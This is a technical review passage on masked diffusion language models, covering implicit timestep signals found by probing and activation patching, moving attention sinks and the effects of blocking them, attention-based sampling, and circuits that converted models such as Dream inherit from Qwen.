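In many diffusion models, the network receives the noise level, or timestep, as an extra input. Masked diffusion models usually omit it, which *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes as standard. A model can instead estimate the timestep by counting the masks in its input, as *DiffusionBERT* (2022) noted.

The estimate is very accurate for long texts. *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) derives the distribution of the timestep for a given number of masks. For a text of 1,024 tokens whose masking probability is drawn uniformly, as in LLaDA's training, the formula gives a standard deviation of at most 1.6 percentage points.

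An implicit timestep is an internal signal that represents this noise level, which the network computes from the masked text. *Your Absorbing Discrete Diffusion Secretly Models the Conditional Distributions of Clean Data* (2024) proves that the ideal prediction depends only on the visible tokens, so it is not obvious why a network would need this signal.

Real networks fall short of this ideal, and the mask fraction could help them set the confidence of their guesses. Suppose a network chooses between two words using only the nearest text. Its guess is right 80% of the time when most of the distant text is visible and 50% of the time when most of it is masked. If both situations are equally common and the network can't distinguish them, it does best by always giving its guess a probability of 0.65, for an average loss of 0.647 nats. If it can use the mask fraction, it can assign 0.8 and 0.5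 instead, which lowers the average loss to 0.597 nats. Training would reward this improvement even if the network never learned to use the distant words.

Catruna and Radoi (2026), in *Induction in Both Directions*, looked for such a signal in the small models where they had found the copying circuit. They trained a linear probe to predict the mask fraction of the whole text from the residual stream at a single position. At the input embeddings, the probe's $R^2$, the share of variation it explains, was about zero, as expected, because one token's embedding contains no information about the other tokens. After the first attention layer, $R^2$ was between 0.82 and 0.91 in all six models, at both masked and visible positions.

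One attention head would be enough to compute the fraction. If it attends equally to every position, its output is

$$f\,v_M + (1-f)\,\bar{v}$$

where $f$ is the mask fraction, $v_M$ is the mask's value vector and $\bar{v}$ is the average value vector of the visible tokens. As $f$ rises, the output moves towards $v_M$, and a linear probe can measure how far. Catruna and Radoi did not identify the heads responsible, so this is only one possible way.

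It also means that a network might carry the signal without having learned to. *Mean Mode Screaming* (2026) found that a probe could read the noise level from an image diffusion network with random, untrained weights. Running the same probe on untrained copies of the small text models would show how much of the 0.82 to 0.91 comes from training.

Catruna and Radoi next tested whether the mask fraction affects predictions. They kept the text around one mask fixed and masked a growing number of distant tokens. The entropy of the prediction rose by 0.29 to 0.45 nats. This alone does not show that the models use the fraction, because masking distant tokens also hides the information in them, which would make even an ideal model less certain.

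Activation patching separates the two explanations better. The researchers ran each model on a heavily masked text and on a lightly masked one, then copied only the part of the residual stream along the mask-fraction direction from the first run into the second. The visible text in the second run stayed the same, but the entropy rose by 13% to 88% of the difference between the two runs, with a mean of about 40%. A change of the same size in a random direction had little effect. If the entropy was 2.0 nats in the lightly masked run and 2.4 in the heavily masked one, a rise of 40% of the difference would bring it to 2.16.

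Catruna and Radoi expected only a partial recovery because the patch changed just one position after the first layer. All other positions still carried the true mask fraction, and later attention layers could read it from them. Part of the difference should also remain because the model could still use the distant words, which were visible in the patched run. The experiment therefore shows that the signal causes some of the uncertainty in these models, but the 40% does not measure its full effect.

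### The same kind of signal in LLaDA and Dream

In *Subliminal Clocks*, Rulli, Fontanari and colleagues (2026) found a related signal in Dream and in LLaDA-1.5, a later version of LLaDA. They trained probes to predict the share of the answer that the sampler had already filled. Small nonlinear probes explained more than half of the variation in this share at every layer of LLaDA. Linear probes worked well in the early and middle layers but failed in the last ones, so the last layers may still hold the information in a form that a linear probe can't read.

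They then intervened on the activations, using each layer's average activation at each of 100 stages of generation. To make the model's state resemble a later stage, they subtracted the current stage's average and added the later stage's average at every position. In the late layers, this raised confidence and lowered entropy. Moving the state towards an earlier stage did the opposite. Random changes of the same size produced no consistent trend and altered the predictions only about half as much.

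Steering early layers had little effect. When Rulli and colleagues changed the signal at layer 6 of LLaDA, the probe's readings returned almost to normal by the final layers, except when the researchers steered towards an extreme stage. Later layers evidently recompute or correct the signal, which supports the explanation for the partial recovery in the small models.

### Do the two findings share a mechanism?

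More masks lower LLaDA's accuracy, and a signal that tracks masking also changes confidence. No experiment connects the signal to the errors, so we don't know whether it causes them.

The two effects are distinct because entropy can rise without changing the most likely token. For example, if the model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.20, 0.70 and 0.10, and extra masks flatten these to 0.28, 0.52 and 0.20, the model is less certain but still answers B. LLaDA always gave its most likely token in the appended-mask test. A 23-point fall in accuracy therefore means that its top choice changed from right to wrong on at least 23% of the questions, which flattening the distribution could not cause by itself.

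The signal may also measure the wrong quantity to explain the errors. In the appended-mask test, no answer token is visible, so the answer is 0% complete whether there are two masks or 200, and only the share of masks in the whole input changes. Rulli and colleagues trained their probes on the completion of the answer, whereas Catruna and Radoi trained theirs on the mask fraction of the whole text. If LLaDA's signal tracks only completion, appending masks would not change it, so it could not explain the errors. Measuring the signal while adding masks would settle this.

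Steering gives some further evidence against a simple link. When Rulli and colleagues moved LLaDA's state towards the start of generation, where nearly everything is masked, accuracy fell from 84.3% to 81.6% on GSM8K and from 69.5% to 63.1% on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several reasoning steps. These losses are much smaller than 23 or 27 points. But the models answered over many steps, which also reduces the damage from appended masks. The steering also acted only at layer 29, a late layer, so it would not reproduce the problem if masks interfere with the use of the prompt in earlier layers.

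A shared cause is still possible. After training with the mask-agnostic loss, LLaDA's confidence and entropy changed more smoothly with the number of masks, and its accuracy held up better. The training might have weakened the signal, or later layers might have learned to ignore it. Researchers could test for a shared cause by appending 200 masks to the original model's input, setting the signal to its value for two masks, and checking whether the correct answers return.

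### When a change in confidence changes the order

At each step, the mask fraction is the same for the whole text. If it lowers the model's confidence equally at every mask, it cannot change which mask the sampler fills first. The table shows invented confidences for three masks.

| Mask | Original confidence | Equal drop | Unequal drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
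| 3 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| **Filled first** | **mask 1** | **mask 1** | **mask 2** |

If the drop is equal at every position, the sampler still fills mask 1. If the most likely token there is also unchanged, the next step starts from the same text, and the same argument applies. The commit order therefore stays the same as long as both conditions hold at every step. The mask fraction can change the ranking only by affecting some positions more than others.

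This argument assumes a sampler that fills a fixed number of masks per step. Some samplers instead fill every mask above a confidence threshold. With a threshold of 0.65, such a sampler would fill masks 1 and 2 together at the original confidences, but only mask 1 after the equal drop. The drop leaves the ranking the same but breaks the tie between masks 1 and 2 in the commit order.

Applying the same change to the logits at every position can also affect predictions unequally. Suppose a rise in the mask fraction halves all logits. One mask has two candidates, with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40. Another has one candidate at 0.62 and 38 others at 0.01 each. The sampler would fill the second mask first. After the change, the top probabilities are 0.55 and 0.17, so it would fill the first mask instead. Halving the logits shifts far more probability to the 38 weak candidates together than to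 the single strong alternative.

In Dream, for example, Rulli and colleagues added the same vector at every position to move the model's state towards the end of generation, and accuracy on GSM8K fell from 68.8% to 23.1%. They read the wrong answers and found that the model often filled in end-of-text tokens too soon, both in the first steps and near the start of the answer. So the added vector favoured particular tokens and altered when they appeared. They did not count these cases or measure the commit order. They also pushed the signal to its maximum at every step, which does not happen in ordinary generation.

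## Attention that moves as the text is filled in

Attention sinks, positions that receive far more attention than average, usually stay at the start of the text in autoregressive models. In masked diffusion models, they appear, move and vanish while the sampler fills in the answer. Their movement often follows the boundary between filled text and masks, so sinks might influence the order in which tokens are filled in, or that order might determine where the sinks go.

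### Why sinks form

Softmax weights add up to 1, so an attention head must assign all of its weight even when no token matches its query. In autoregressive models, the surplus weight usually goes to the first token, the only one that every position can attend to under the causal mask.

A head's output is a weighted average of value vectors, so attending to a sink has little effect if the sink's value vector is short. *One Token Is Enough* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared the lengths of these vectors for 10,000 sinks and 10,000 ordinary tokens. Sinks averaged 2.36 and ordinary tokens 7.60 in LLaDA, compared with 3.15 and 7.79 in Dream. If a head in LLaDA puts 90% of its weight on an average sink and 10% on an average ordinary token, its output is at most 2.9 long, compared with up to 7.6 if it attends only to ordinary tokens. A sink therefore lets a head keep its output small when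 it has no useful information to add.

### How much attention makes a sink

In *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models*, which appeared in the Findings of ACL in July 2026, Rulli and colleagues define sinks separately for each head, layer and denoising step. They first average the attention that token $j$ receives from all $S$ tokens:

$$\bar{A}_j = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S}A_{ij}$$

Token $j$ is a sink if this average exceeds the mean for the other tokens by more than a threshold $\epsilon$:

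$$\bar{A}_j > \frac{1}{S-1}\sum_{k\neq j}\bar{A}_k + \epsilon$$

The paper sets $\epsilon = 3$, which can't be right for the formula as written, because attention weights and their averages never exceed 1 and so no token could be a sink. The paper gives no unit for the threshold. Most likely, it applies to the sum of the attention a token receives instead of the average. These sums have a mean of 1, so a sink would need a sum of $1 + 3(S-1)/S$, just under four times the mean.

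In a text of 64 tokens, that is about 6% of all the attention. If the 3 meant percentage points instead, the cutoff would be 4.5%. Either reading could fit the report that the threshold excludes at least 96% of tokens at that length. But in a longer text of 512 tokens, the cutoffs would be 0.8% and 3.2%, so the number of sinks depends heavily on which unit is meant.

### Different movements in LLaDA, Dream and MMaDA

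Rulli and colleagues studied the instruction-tuned versions of LLaDA-8B, Dream-7B and MMaDA-8B, a multimodal model trained from LLaDA.

LLaDA's sinks often stay in one place for several steps and then vanish, although one lasted only one step. They tend to move right as the sampler completes blocks. Deeper layers have fewer sinks, usually one or two each. In some of these layers, masked positions attend to one sink and filled positions to another, and each position switches when it receives its token.

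Dream's attention sinks often start at the rightmost mask and move left, regardless of which tokens are there. This is clearest in the early layers. Rulli and colleagues suggest that Dream relies on position because its weights came from an autoregressive model. MMaDA has few sinks, and most of them stay where they first appear. Since MMaDA was trained from LLaDA, diffusion training alone doesn't determine how much sinks move.

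In Rulli and colleagues' count over 30 generations, newlines and masks each made up about 37% of LLaDA's sinks, and no other token exceeded 5%. Elsewhere, however, they describe LLaDA's sinks as forming on punctuation, whitespace and end-of-sequence tokens. In Dream, masks accounted for 32% of sinks and newlines for 9%.

The large share of masks matters because a sink on a mask can last only until the sampler fills that position. Filling it changes its key vector, and the attention may then go elsewhere. Some of the movement therefore results automatically from generation.

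Myrzakhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models*, measured the movement with the average position of the sinks at step $t$, weighted by the attention $m_t(i)$ that each one receives:

$$c_t = \frac{\sum_{i\in \mathcal{S}_t} m_t(i)\, i}{\sum_{i\in \mathcal{S}_t} m_t(i)}$$

Here $\mathcal{S}_t$ is the set of sinks. The variance of $c_t$ over a generation was close to zero in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 but orders of magnitude larger in LLaDA and Dream.

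Myrzakhan and colleagues report that the sinks in diffusion models drift from earlier to later positions, which seems to contradict the leftward movement that Rulli and colleagues found in Dream. The two studies may be measuring different things, since Rulli and colleagues plotted individual heads and found the movement mainly in early layers, whereas Myrzakhan and colleagues combined all heads and layers.

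The weighted average can also change without any sink moving. Suppose there are sinks at positions 10 and 200, and the first receives three times as much attention as the second. The average position is 57.5. If the two sinks swap shares of attention, the average becomes 152.5.

### Attention floating

Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing the Attention Floating Mechanism in Masked Diffusion Models*, call the same general behaviour "attention floating". They define a sink in nearly the same way, but first average the attention over all heads in a layer. In one example from LLaDA's first layer, attention concentrated mainly around position 17 until step 14, then at position 34, and at position 46 after step 26.

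They also measured how much attention these tokens absorb in total:

$$\mathrm{Absorb}(F,\ell) = 100\% \times \sum_{j\in F} A_j^{\ell}$$

where $F$ is the set of floating tokens and $A_j^{\ell}$ is the average attention that token $j$ receives in layer $\ell$. In Llama and Qwen, the first token alone absorbed a very large share across the layers. In LLaDA and Dream, the floating tokens together absorbed less than that single token. Dai and colleagues therefore agree with Rulli and colleagues that sinks in diffusion models are more numerous, weaker and less stable, and that most are not content words.

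The two studies' results differ on masks. Of the floating tokens that Dai and colleagues counted, only about 2% were masks, while 61% were newlines and 29% were end-of-text tokens. Averaging over heads could explain much of the difference. If each of 32 heads gave 30% of its attention to a different mask, each of those masks would average about 1%, while a newline that received 10% in every head would average 10%. The studies also used different tasks, and a long prompt leaves masks with a smaller share of the text.

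**Early and late layers.** Dai and colleagues split the attention score into the lengths of the query and key vectors and the angle $\theta$ between them:

$$q^\top k = \lVert q\rVert\,\lVert k\rVert\cos\theta$$

In the shallow layers, floating tokens hardly stood out. Their advantage peaked at intermediate depth, where both the lengths and the angle favoured them. After about layer 20, only the angle still favoured them, and other tokens' scores rose. Dai and colleagues conclude that shallow layers build a structural framework and deep layers focus on content, although in their measurements the structural tokens stand out most in the middle layers.

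The second test located retrieval heads, which give much of their attention to a relevant piece of context while the model generates its answer. These heads were mostly in the middle and deep layers, which supports the idea that content matters more in those layers. Neither test changed the attention, so they don't show that the floating tokens prepare the later retrieval.

Dai and colleagues argue that floating attention helps the models use information in the prompt. They asked the models questions with and without retrieved passages and averaged accuracy and F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, over five datasets.

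| Model | Without passages | With passages | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 28.9 | 36.3 | 7.4 |
| Qwen | 28.1 | 37.7 | 9.6 |
| Dream | 26.2 | 39.4 | 13.2 |
| LLaDA | 22.5 | 48.2 | 25.7 |

The diffusion models gained more than twice as much on average, mostly because of LLaDA. Dream gained only 3.6 points more than Qwen. The models also differ in training and in how well they answered without the passages, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of floating attention.

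Dai and colleagues varied the position of the one useful document among distractors and found that accuracy changed less in the diffusion models than in the autoregressive ones. This may be consistent with the locality bias that Piskorz and colleagues found, since LLaDA can retrieve a single fact from any position in its trained context. But the diffusion models were also stable when the answer required several scattered documents, which is harder to reconcile with a strong locality bias.

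Dai and colleagues also traced attention through all the layers by multiplying the layers' attention matrices, after adjusting for the residual stream. The strongest flow moved with the useful document in LLaDA and Dream, but stayed on the first token in Llama and Qwen. This method ignores the value vectors, so it can score a sink with a short value vector as highly as a word that contributes a lot of information. The flow to the first token in autoregressive models may therefore be poor evidence of how they use the document.

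### Blocking the sinks

To test whether the models depend on their sinks, Rulli and colleagues blocked attention to them during generation. At each step, they ranked the sinks in every head and layer using the previous step's attention map, then set the scores of the top 1, 5 or 10 to minus infinity. The softmax then gives those tokens zero weight and divides their share among the others. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

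| Model and test | None blocked | 1 blocked | 5 blocked | 10 blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, GSM8K | 76 | 75 | 73 | 55 |
| Dream, GSM8K | 82 | 79 | 78 | 75 |
| MMaDA, GSM8K | 54 | 53 | 54 | 37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 85 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| LLaDA, HumanEval | 37 | 37 | 39 | 35 |
| Dream, HumanEval | 60 | 64 | 61 | 57 |
| MMaDA, HumanEval | 16 | 16 | 18 | 9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HumanEval | 66 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

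Llama lost nearly all its accuracy when one sink was blocked, while the diffusion models lost little. The paper puts their loss at under 1%, but Dream fell by 3 points on GSM8K. With ten sinks blocked, LLaDA lost 21 points on GSM8K and MMaDA lost 17. There was no control run with ten ordinary tokens blocked, so these losses might come from blocking that many tokens of any kind.

The comparison with Llama is also uneven. For Llama, Rulli and colleagues chose the sinks using only the last token's attention. More importantly, Llama's sink stays in place, so blocking the previous step's sink always blocks the current one. When a sink in a diffusion model has just moved, the procedure blocks its old position and misses the new one. Blocking one sink may also matter less when several share the surplus attention.

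Rulli and colleagues suggest that diffusion models tolerate a blocked sink because their attention runs in both directions and their sampler fills only the most confident positions. Blocking a sink probably lowers confidence at the positions that depended on it, so the sampler leaves them for later. If this is right, accuracy holds up because the commit order changes. Rulli and colleagues did not test this, and it can't be checked from the accuracy figures because different orders can produce the same text, as three did in the example about the capital of France.

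Myrzakhan and colleagues found further signs that diffusion models can do without some of what sinks contribute. They removed weights from LLaDA without retraining it, using importance scores that counted activity at the sinks less. With half the weights removed, the model averaged 53.2% on eight benchmarks, compared with 52.7% for the standard version of the same pruning method. The difference is small, and GSM8K accuracy was about a point lower. Unlike the earlier sink-removal test, this experiment left the sinks available during generation.

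### Giving the model a fixed sink

Zhang and colleagues did the opposite and added a sink that never moves. They trained models with one extra token at the start of the text. Every other token can attend to it, but it can attend only to itself, so it gathers no information from the text.

In one variant, they also set the token's value vector to zero in every layer. The output of a head at position $i$ is then

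$$o_i = \frac{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ij}}v_j}{e^{s_{i0}}+\sum_{j}e^{s_{ij}}}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the score between positions $i$ and $j$, and $s_{i0}$ is the score for the added token. The token contributes nothing to the numerator, but a high $s_{i0}$ makes the denominator larger and the whole output smaller. Each head can therefore turn itself down without sending attention to a word or a mask.

Zhang and colleagues trained three pairs of models, two from Qwen2.5 weights and one from scratch. Only one model in each pair has the extra token. The last column of the table is calculated from their eight benchmarks, and all figures are in per cent.

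| Model | HellaSwag | GSM8K | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, from Qwen2.5 | 35.2 → 48.9 | 46.9 → 49.2 | 40.6 → 45.8 |
| 1.5B, from Qwen2.5 | 59.5 → 61.3 | 57.8 → 58.5 | 53.9 → 55.4 |
| 0.5B, from scratch | 31.6 → 40.4 | 35.0 → 35.2 | 34.4 → 39.9 |

The average score rose in all three pairs, although some individual scores fell. In the first pair, the score on Social IQa, a test of everyday social reasoning, fell by 2.5 points. The average gain was smallest in the largest model. Zhang and colleagues did not retrain LLaDA or Dream, so it is unclear whether models of that size would benefit.

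In smaller tests with the 0.5B model, the token worked about equally well at the start and the end of the text. Two or four extra tokens were no better than one, and the zero-value variant matched the ordinary one. The token therefore seems to help by absorbing surplus attention, not by storing information.

Zhang and colleagues argue that moving sinks make generation unstable from one denoising step to the next. If so, the fixed sink should help most when the model writes an answer over many steps. But scores on GSM8K, the only one of the eight tests that requires a worked solution, rose by just 2.3, 0.7 and 0.2 points. Scores rose most on tests such as HellaSwag, where the model chooses between given endings, and LAMBADA, where it predicts one word. The fixed sink may simply improve single predictions. Fine-tuning before the GSM8K test could also have narrowed the gap between the models.

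### Choosing positions by attention

*Attention-Based Sampler for Diffusion Language Models* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses attention instead of confidence to choose which mask to fill. The sampler averages the attention weights over all layers and heads, then adds up the attention each mask receives from other positions. It puts the most likely token in the mask with the highest total, so masks that act as sinks are, in effect, filled first.

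The reasoning is that filling position $i$ before position $j$ does more harm if $i$ depends heavily on $j$. Zhou and colleagues use attention as a measure of this dependence, so up to a constant factor, the order should minimise

$$\sum_{i\neq j}\mathbb{I}[\,i\text{ filled before }j\,]\;A_{ij}$$

If position 2 gives 0.6 of its attention to position 1, and position 1 gives 0.1 to position 2, filling position 1 first incurs a penalty of 0.1 and filling position 2 first incurs a penalty of 0.6. Finding the best order for a whole block is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for long blocks. Zhou and colleagues therefore approximate the penalty for giving a position a certain rank by averaging it over all orders in which the position has that rank. Under this approximation, the best order runs from the most attended position to the least.

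The derivation assumes a one-layer Transformer whose attention weights stay the same as the sampler fills in tokens. Moving sinks violate the second assumption. The argument also treats a large attention weight as a sign that a position will supply important information, but sinks have short value vectors, which suggests that they often supply little.

Even so, the sampler did slightly better than the alternatives. The table gives average accuracy on two maths and two coding tests, with one token filled per step under the attention rule. Fast-dLLM v2 is another diffusion model that fills text in blocks.

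| Model | Highest confidence | Best other existing sampler | Most attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-dLLM v2 7B | 54.7% | 56.6% | 57.7% |
| LLaDA-1.5 8B | 51.0% | 51.0% | 52.8% |
| Fast-dLLM v2 1.5B | 39.7% | 40.5% | 41.3% |

In LLaDA-1.5, the advantage over filling by confidence came almost entirely from code. It was 2.4 points on HumanEval and 4.8 on MBPP, but less than 0.3 on each maths test. A parallel version, which fills several positions at once if they have both high confidence and high attention, was about as accurate. On GSM8K, it reached 84.2% with Fast-dLLM v2 7B at 95 tokens per second, while filling one token at a time by confidence gave 82.7% at 35 tokens per second.

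This experiment changes the commit order but not the attention mechanism, so it can't show that sinks cause the usual order. It does show that ranking masks by confidence and ranking them by attention produce different orders. Both rules take the most likely token from the same network, so their accuracy could differ only if they sometimes filled positions in a different order.

### Do sinks set the order or follow it?

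In LLaDA, at least the broad movement of the sinks to the right probably results from the order in which the text is filled in. Rulli and colleagues used blocks of 32 tokens, which the sampler fills from left to right regardless of where the sinks are. The sinks might still influence which position the sampler fills first within a block.

Dream has no such blocks, but its sinks are harder to match to the order in which it commits tokens. Li and colleagues found that Dream fills the leftmost remaining mask in 92% of steps. In a 256-token answer filled one token at a time, that leaves about 20 steps for any other position. The rightmost mask could move left by only about 20 positions before the very end, so a sink attached to it would barely move for most of the run.

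Dream may have filled the right end early in the runs that Rulli and colleagues plotted, perhaps with end-of-text tokens, or the sinks may move independently of the last mask. In one of their examples, a sink was at the far right at step 32 and nearer the centre at step 33. A single step normally fills only a few positions, so the sink seems to have jumped rather than followed the masks. Forcing Dream to fill positions in another order, such as from right to left, would show whether the sinks' movement depends on the order.

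None of these studies reports the commit order after blocking sinks. Rulli and colleagues blocked them during generation but recorded only accuracy. Their LLaDA setup would also have hidden most changes in order, because it generates text block by block, which fixes the order of 88% of position pairs in a 256-token answer. A change would be much easier to detect in Dream, which doesn't generate in blocks.

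## What remains of left-to-right processing in converted models

Dream may have inherited its strong left-to-right order from Qwen2.5-7B, the autoregressive model whose weights it started from. This could come from the way Dream reads off its predictions, the computations in Qwen's weights, or both.

### The shifted prediction

Conversion changes little in the network itself. *Don't Retrain, Align* (2026) describes a procedure for a Qwen-style model in which only the attention pattern changes. Dream also keeps Qwen's convention of predicting each token from the vector one position to the left. Ye and colleagues chose this to keep diffusion training from disrupting what the model had already learned.

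The convention treats masks differently depending on what is to their left. Suppose the sampler has filled positions 1 and 5 of "The capital is Paris."

| Mask | Visible neighbour | LLaDA predicts it from | Dream predicts it from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | "The", on the left | position 2, a mask | position 1, "The" |
| 3 | none | position 3, a mask | position 2, a mask |
| 4 | the full stop, on the right | position 4, a mask | position 3, a mask |

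Dream predicts the word at position 2 from a vector that starts out as "The", which is almost the same task as the next-word prediction Qwen was trained on. It predicts the word at position 4 from a vector that starts out as a mask, which Qwen's training never included. If this makes Dream more confident at masks that follow visible text, a confidence-based sampler will tend to fill position 2 before position 4. It will then tend to fill position 3, which now follows visible text too. For the same reason, the sampler would tend to start an answer at its first mask, which follows the prompt, and continue from left to right.

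Dream's output shift may carry a left-to-right positional bias forward, but this is inferred from the model's design, and no study has measured the effect. *Reconsidering Positional Supervision in Masked Diffusion Language Model Training* (2026) states that it does, and leaves Dream out of its experiments partly for that reason, but doesn't test the claim. The effect could be small, because a previous-token head can copy a visible left neighbour into a masked position within one layer, which gives an unshifted model access to the same information. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) proves that a Transformer with shifted outputs is as expressive as one without, so the shift doesn't force any particular order, though it could still make one order easier to learn.

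Fu, Whalen and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing this in *Efficient-DLM*, where they converted Qwen2.5-1.5B in several ways, most of them with 50 billion tokens of training. Dropping the shift raised average accuracy on six coding and maths tests from 18.1% to 19.3% with fully bidirectional attention, and from 37.7% to 38.4% when attention was bidirectional only within blocks of 16 tokens. Fu and colleagues suggest that the shift makes the task harder because the model has to use the vector at a masked position both to work out the missing token and to predict the one after it. That difficulty arises only when a mask follows another mask, so it fits the inference above. *BlockVLA* (2026) likewise found that a robot-control model did slightly better without the shift, succeeding in 95.8% of trials instead of 94.2% by the end of training. Neither comparison recorded the order in which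 the models filled in tokens.

Fu and colleagues recorded the order in which a model trained with their default recipe, which has no shift, fills positions. On GSM8K, positions further to the right in a block were filled later, even when the sampler filled one position per step. A converted model can therefore favor left-to-right order without the shift. But this model had always trained with complete text to the left of each block and masks only inside it, which could produce that preference by itself. Plotting the same curve for the shifted version would show whether the shift adds to the preference.

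### Which of Qwen's circuits Dream still uses

Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, looked for inherited computation directly. They compared Qwen2.5-7B with Dream, and LLaMA-2-7B with DiffuLLaMA, an earlier converted model. Their method finds a circuit for one task at a time:

1. Take a prompt and a corrupted version of it that calls for a different answer. In a converted model, the masks are the same in both versions and only the visible text changes.
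2. Treat the network as a graph in which attention heads and MLP layers are the nodes. An edge joins two nodes if the output of one feeds into the other.
3. Estimate how much the score of the correct answer would change if an edge carried its signal from the corrupted prompt. Patching every edge separately would take too many runs, so the method uses gradients, averaged over points between the two prompts.
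4. Keep the 1,000 edges with the largest estimated effects.

Kong and colleagues applied it to four tasks, with 500 examples each that both models in a pair had answered correctly.

- **Names:** complete "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a toy to" with "Mary".
- **Years:** give a year later than the one in the prompt.
- **Infilling:** restore a phrase in the middle of a sentence.
- **Countdown:** combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target.

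They call the first two tasks causal and the last two global, based on whether Dream's predictions of the answer's tokens become more certain when it is given the text after them as well as the text before.

To compare two circuits, they divide the number of shared edges by the number of edges in either circuit, which gives the Jaccard index. With 1,000 edges in each circuit, an index of 0.193 means about 324 shared edges. They also compute the average layer of each circuit, weighted by attribution:

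$$\mathrm{CoG} = \frac{\sum_l l\,A_l}{\sum_l A_l}$$

where $A_l$ is the total attribution of the components in layer $l$. In the table, the numbers of shared edges are calculated from the Jaccard indices, which stand in brackets.

| Task | Edges Dream shares with Qwen | Average layer, Qwen → Dream | Edges DiffuLLaMA shares with LLaMA-2 | Average layer, LLaMA-2 → DiffuLLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
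| Names | 324 (0.193) | 17.5 → 20.4 | 162 (0.088) | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Years | 450 (0.290) | 18.7 → 14.4 | 102 (0.054) | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Infilling | 367 (0.225) | 13.7 → 3.8 | 35 (0.018) | 13.1 → 3.9 |
| Countdown | 16 (0.008) | 16.5 → 4.8 | 62 (0.032) | 17.1 → 5.3 |

Kong and colleagues conclude that converted models keep the autoregressive circuit for tasks where the preceding text is enough to find the answer, and build a new one in the early layers for other tasks. Dream's circuit for the Countdown task, for example, shares hardly any edges with the autoregressive one and sits almost 12 layers earlier.

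The overlap figures don't support the general rule for Dream, because it shares more edges with Qwen on infilling than on the names task. The case for treating infilling as rewired therefore depends on the circuit's average layer, which varies with the number of denoising steps. Dream's average layer was 3.8 with three steps, but about 10.6 when Kong and colleagues repeated the analysis with two and four. With two or four steps, the shift from Qwen is only about three layers, smaller than on the years task, which supposedly keeps its circuit.

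Answer length is another possible explanation. In Dream, the answer is one token long for names, two for years, three for infilling and twelve for Countdown, and in the main results the circuits move earlier in that same order. Because of the shifted prediction, Dream predicts the single missing name from a visible word, as Qwen would. In Countdown, it initially predicts 11 of the 12 tokens from masks. Dream may keep Qwen's circuit when it predicts from a visible word and need a different one when it predicts from a mask, whether or not the task is "global". Kong and colleagues varied the number of denoising steps but not the answer length, so their results can't rule this out. Testing Countdown with all but one token of the expression filled in would help.

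Ablation gives better evidence that the shared edges matter. Removing the edges common to both circuits cut accuracy on names to 28.1%, while removing the same number of non-shared edges left it at 92.4%. The two sets may not have been matched on attribution, so the larger effect of the shared edges may be partly due to their higher attribution rank. The overlap also depends on the corrupted prompt. With a harder corruption that swapped the two names, the Jaccard index for Dream and Qwen doubled to 0.390.

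On Countdown, Kong and colleagues removed the most important components in layers 2 to 8 of the converted model, and accuracy fell from 91.2% to 35.2%. Removing random or later components left accuracy at 89.4%. The early layers clearly matter, but without the same test on the autoregressive model, the result doesn't show that they matter more after conversion.

The logit lens suggests that components behave differently after conversion, even where the circuits overlap. In Qwen, a few heads strongly favour particular names. In Dream, names appear more often among the top ten tokens of the important components (13.2% against 7.9%), but individual components respond less sharply. On a measure of how much a component's preference for names rises when a name appears, the median is 0.90 in Qwen and 0.31 in Dream. Kong and colleagues describe this as a move from specialised components to distributed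 ones. Part of the difference may come from the measurement, because they followed autoregressive models across token positions but converted models across denoising steps at fixed positions.

The neuron results are weaker. Kong and colleagues automatically generated descriptions of active neurons in the first five layers. LLaMA-2 had 2,821 neurons described as responding to descriptive adjectives in the names task and 1,012 described as responding to numerical values in Countdown, while DiffuLLaMA had no more than about 200 in any category on either task. Kong and colleagues take this to mean that early layers become less specialised. They also call the descriptions noisy and interpret only their overall distribution. The most common description for DiffuLLaMA's neurons in Countdown, an arithmetic task, was "synonyms for happiness or joy", so the descriptions may be a poor guide to what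 the neurons do.

### Layers that still resemble Qwen's

Two other studies compared whole layers instead of circuits and found Dream very close to Qwen. Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*, measured the cosine similarity between a token's vectors in successive layers. A value near 1 means the layer hardly changed the vector's direction. In LLaDA, the similarity stays above 0.95 through layers 1 to 13 and falls later. Neither Qwen nor Dream has this plateau, and Dream's curve follows Qwen's closely at every depth.

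Goel and colleagues tested whether similar layers are redundant by skipping the layers with the highest similarity, but never two in a row. The table shows the share of its original score each model kept, averaged here over their two maths and two coding tests.

| Layers skipped | LLaDA Instruct | Qwen2.5 Instruct | Dream Instruct | Dream base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 102% | 85% | 85% | 78% |
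| 4 | 93% | 43% | 29% | 65% |
| 6 | 92% | 5% | 4% | 17% |

LLaDA can lose six of its 32 layers with little drop in performance, while Qwen and Dream, with 28 layers each, fail almost completely. Goel and colleagues note that the base version of Dream degrades more gradually than Qwen and suggest that diffusion training partly restructured it. But the Qwen model they tested is instruction-tuned, and the instruction-tuned Dream does no better than Qwen, so these figures provide little evidence of restructuring.

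Goel and colleagues also report that Qwen and Dream have a strong "recency bias" at every depth, whereas LLaDA has one mainly in its later layers. They measure this bias as low similarity between the vectors of neighbouring tokens in the same layer. Unlike the locality bias that Piskorz and colleagues measured, it doesn't show which tokens influence a prediction, since neighbouring vectors could differ greatly even in a model that uses distant text well.

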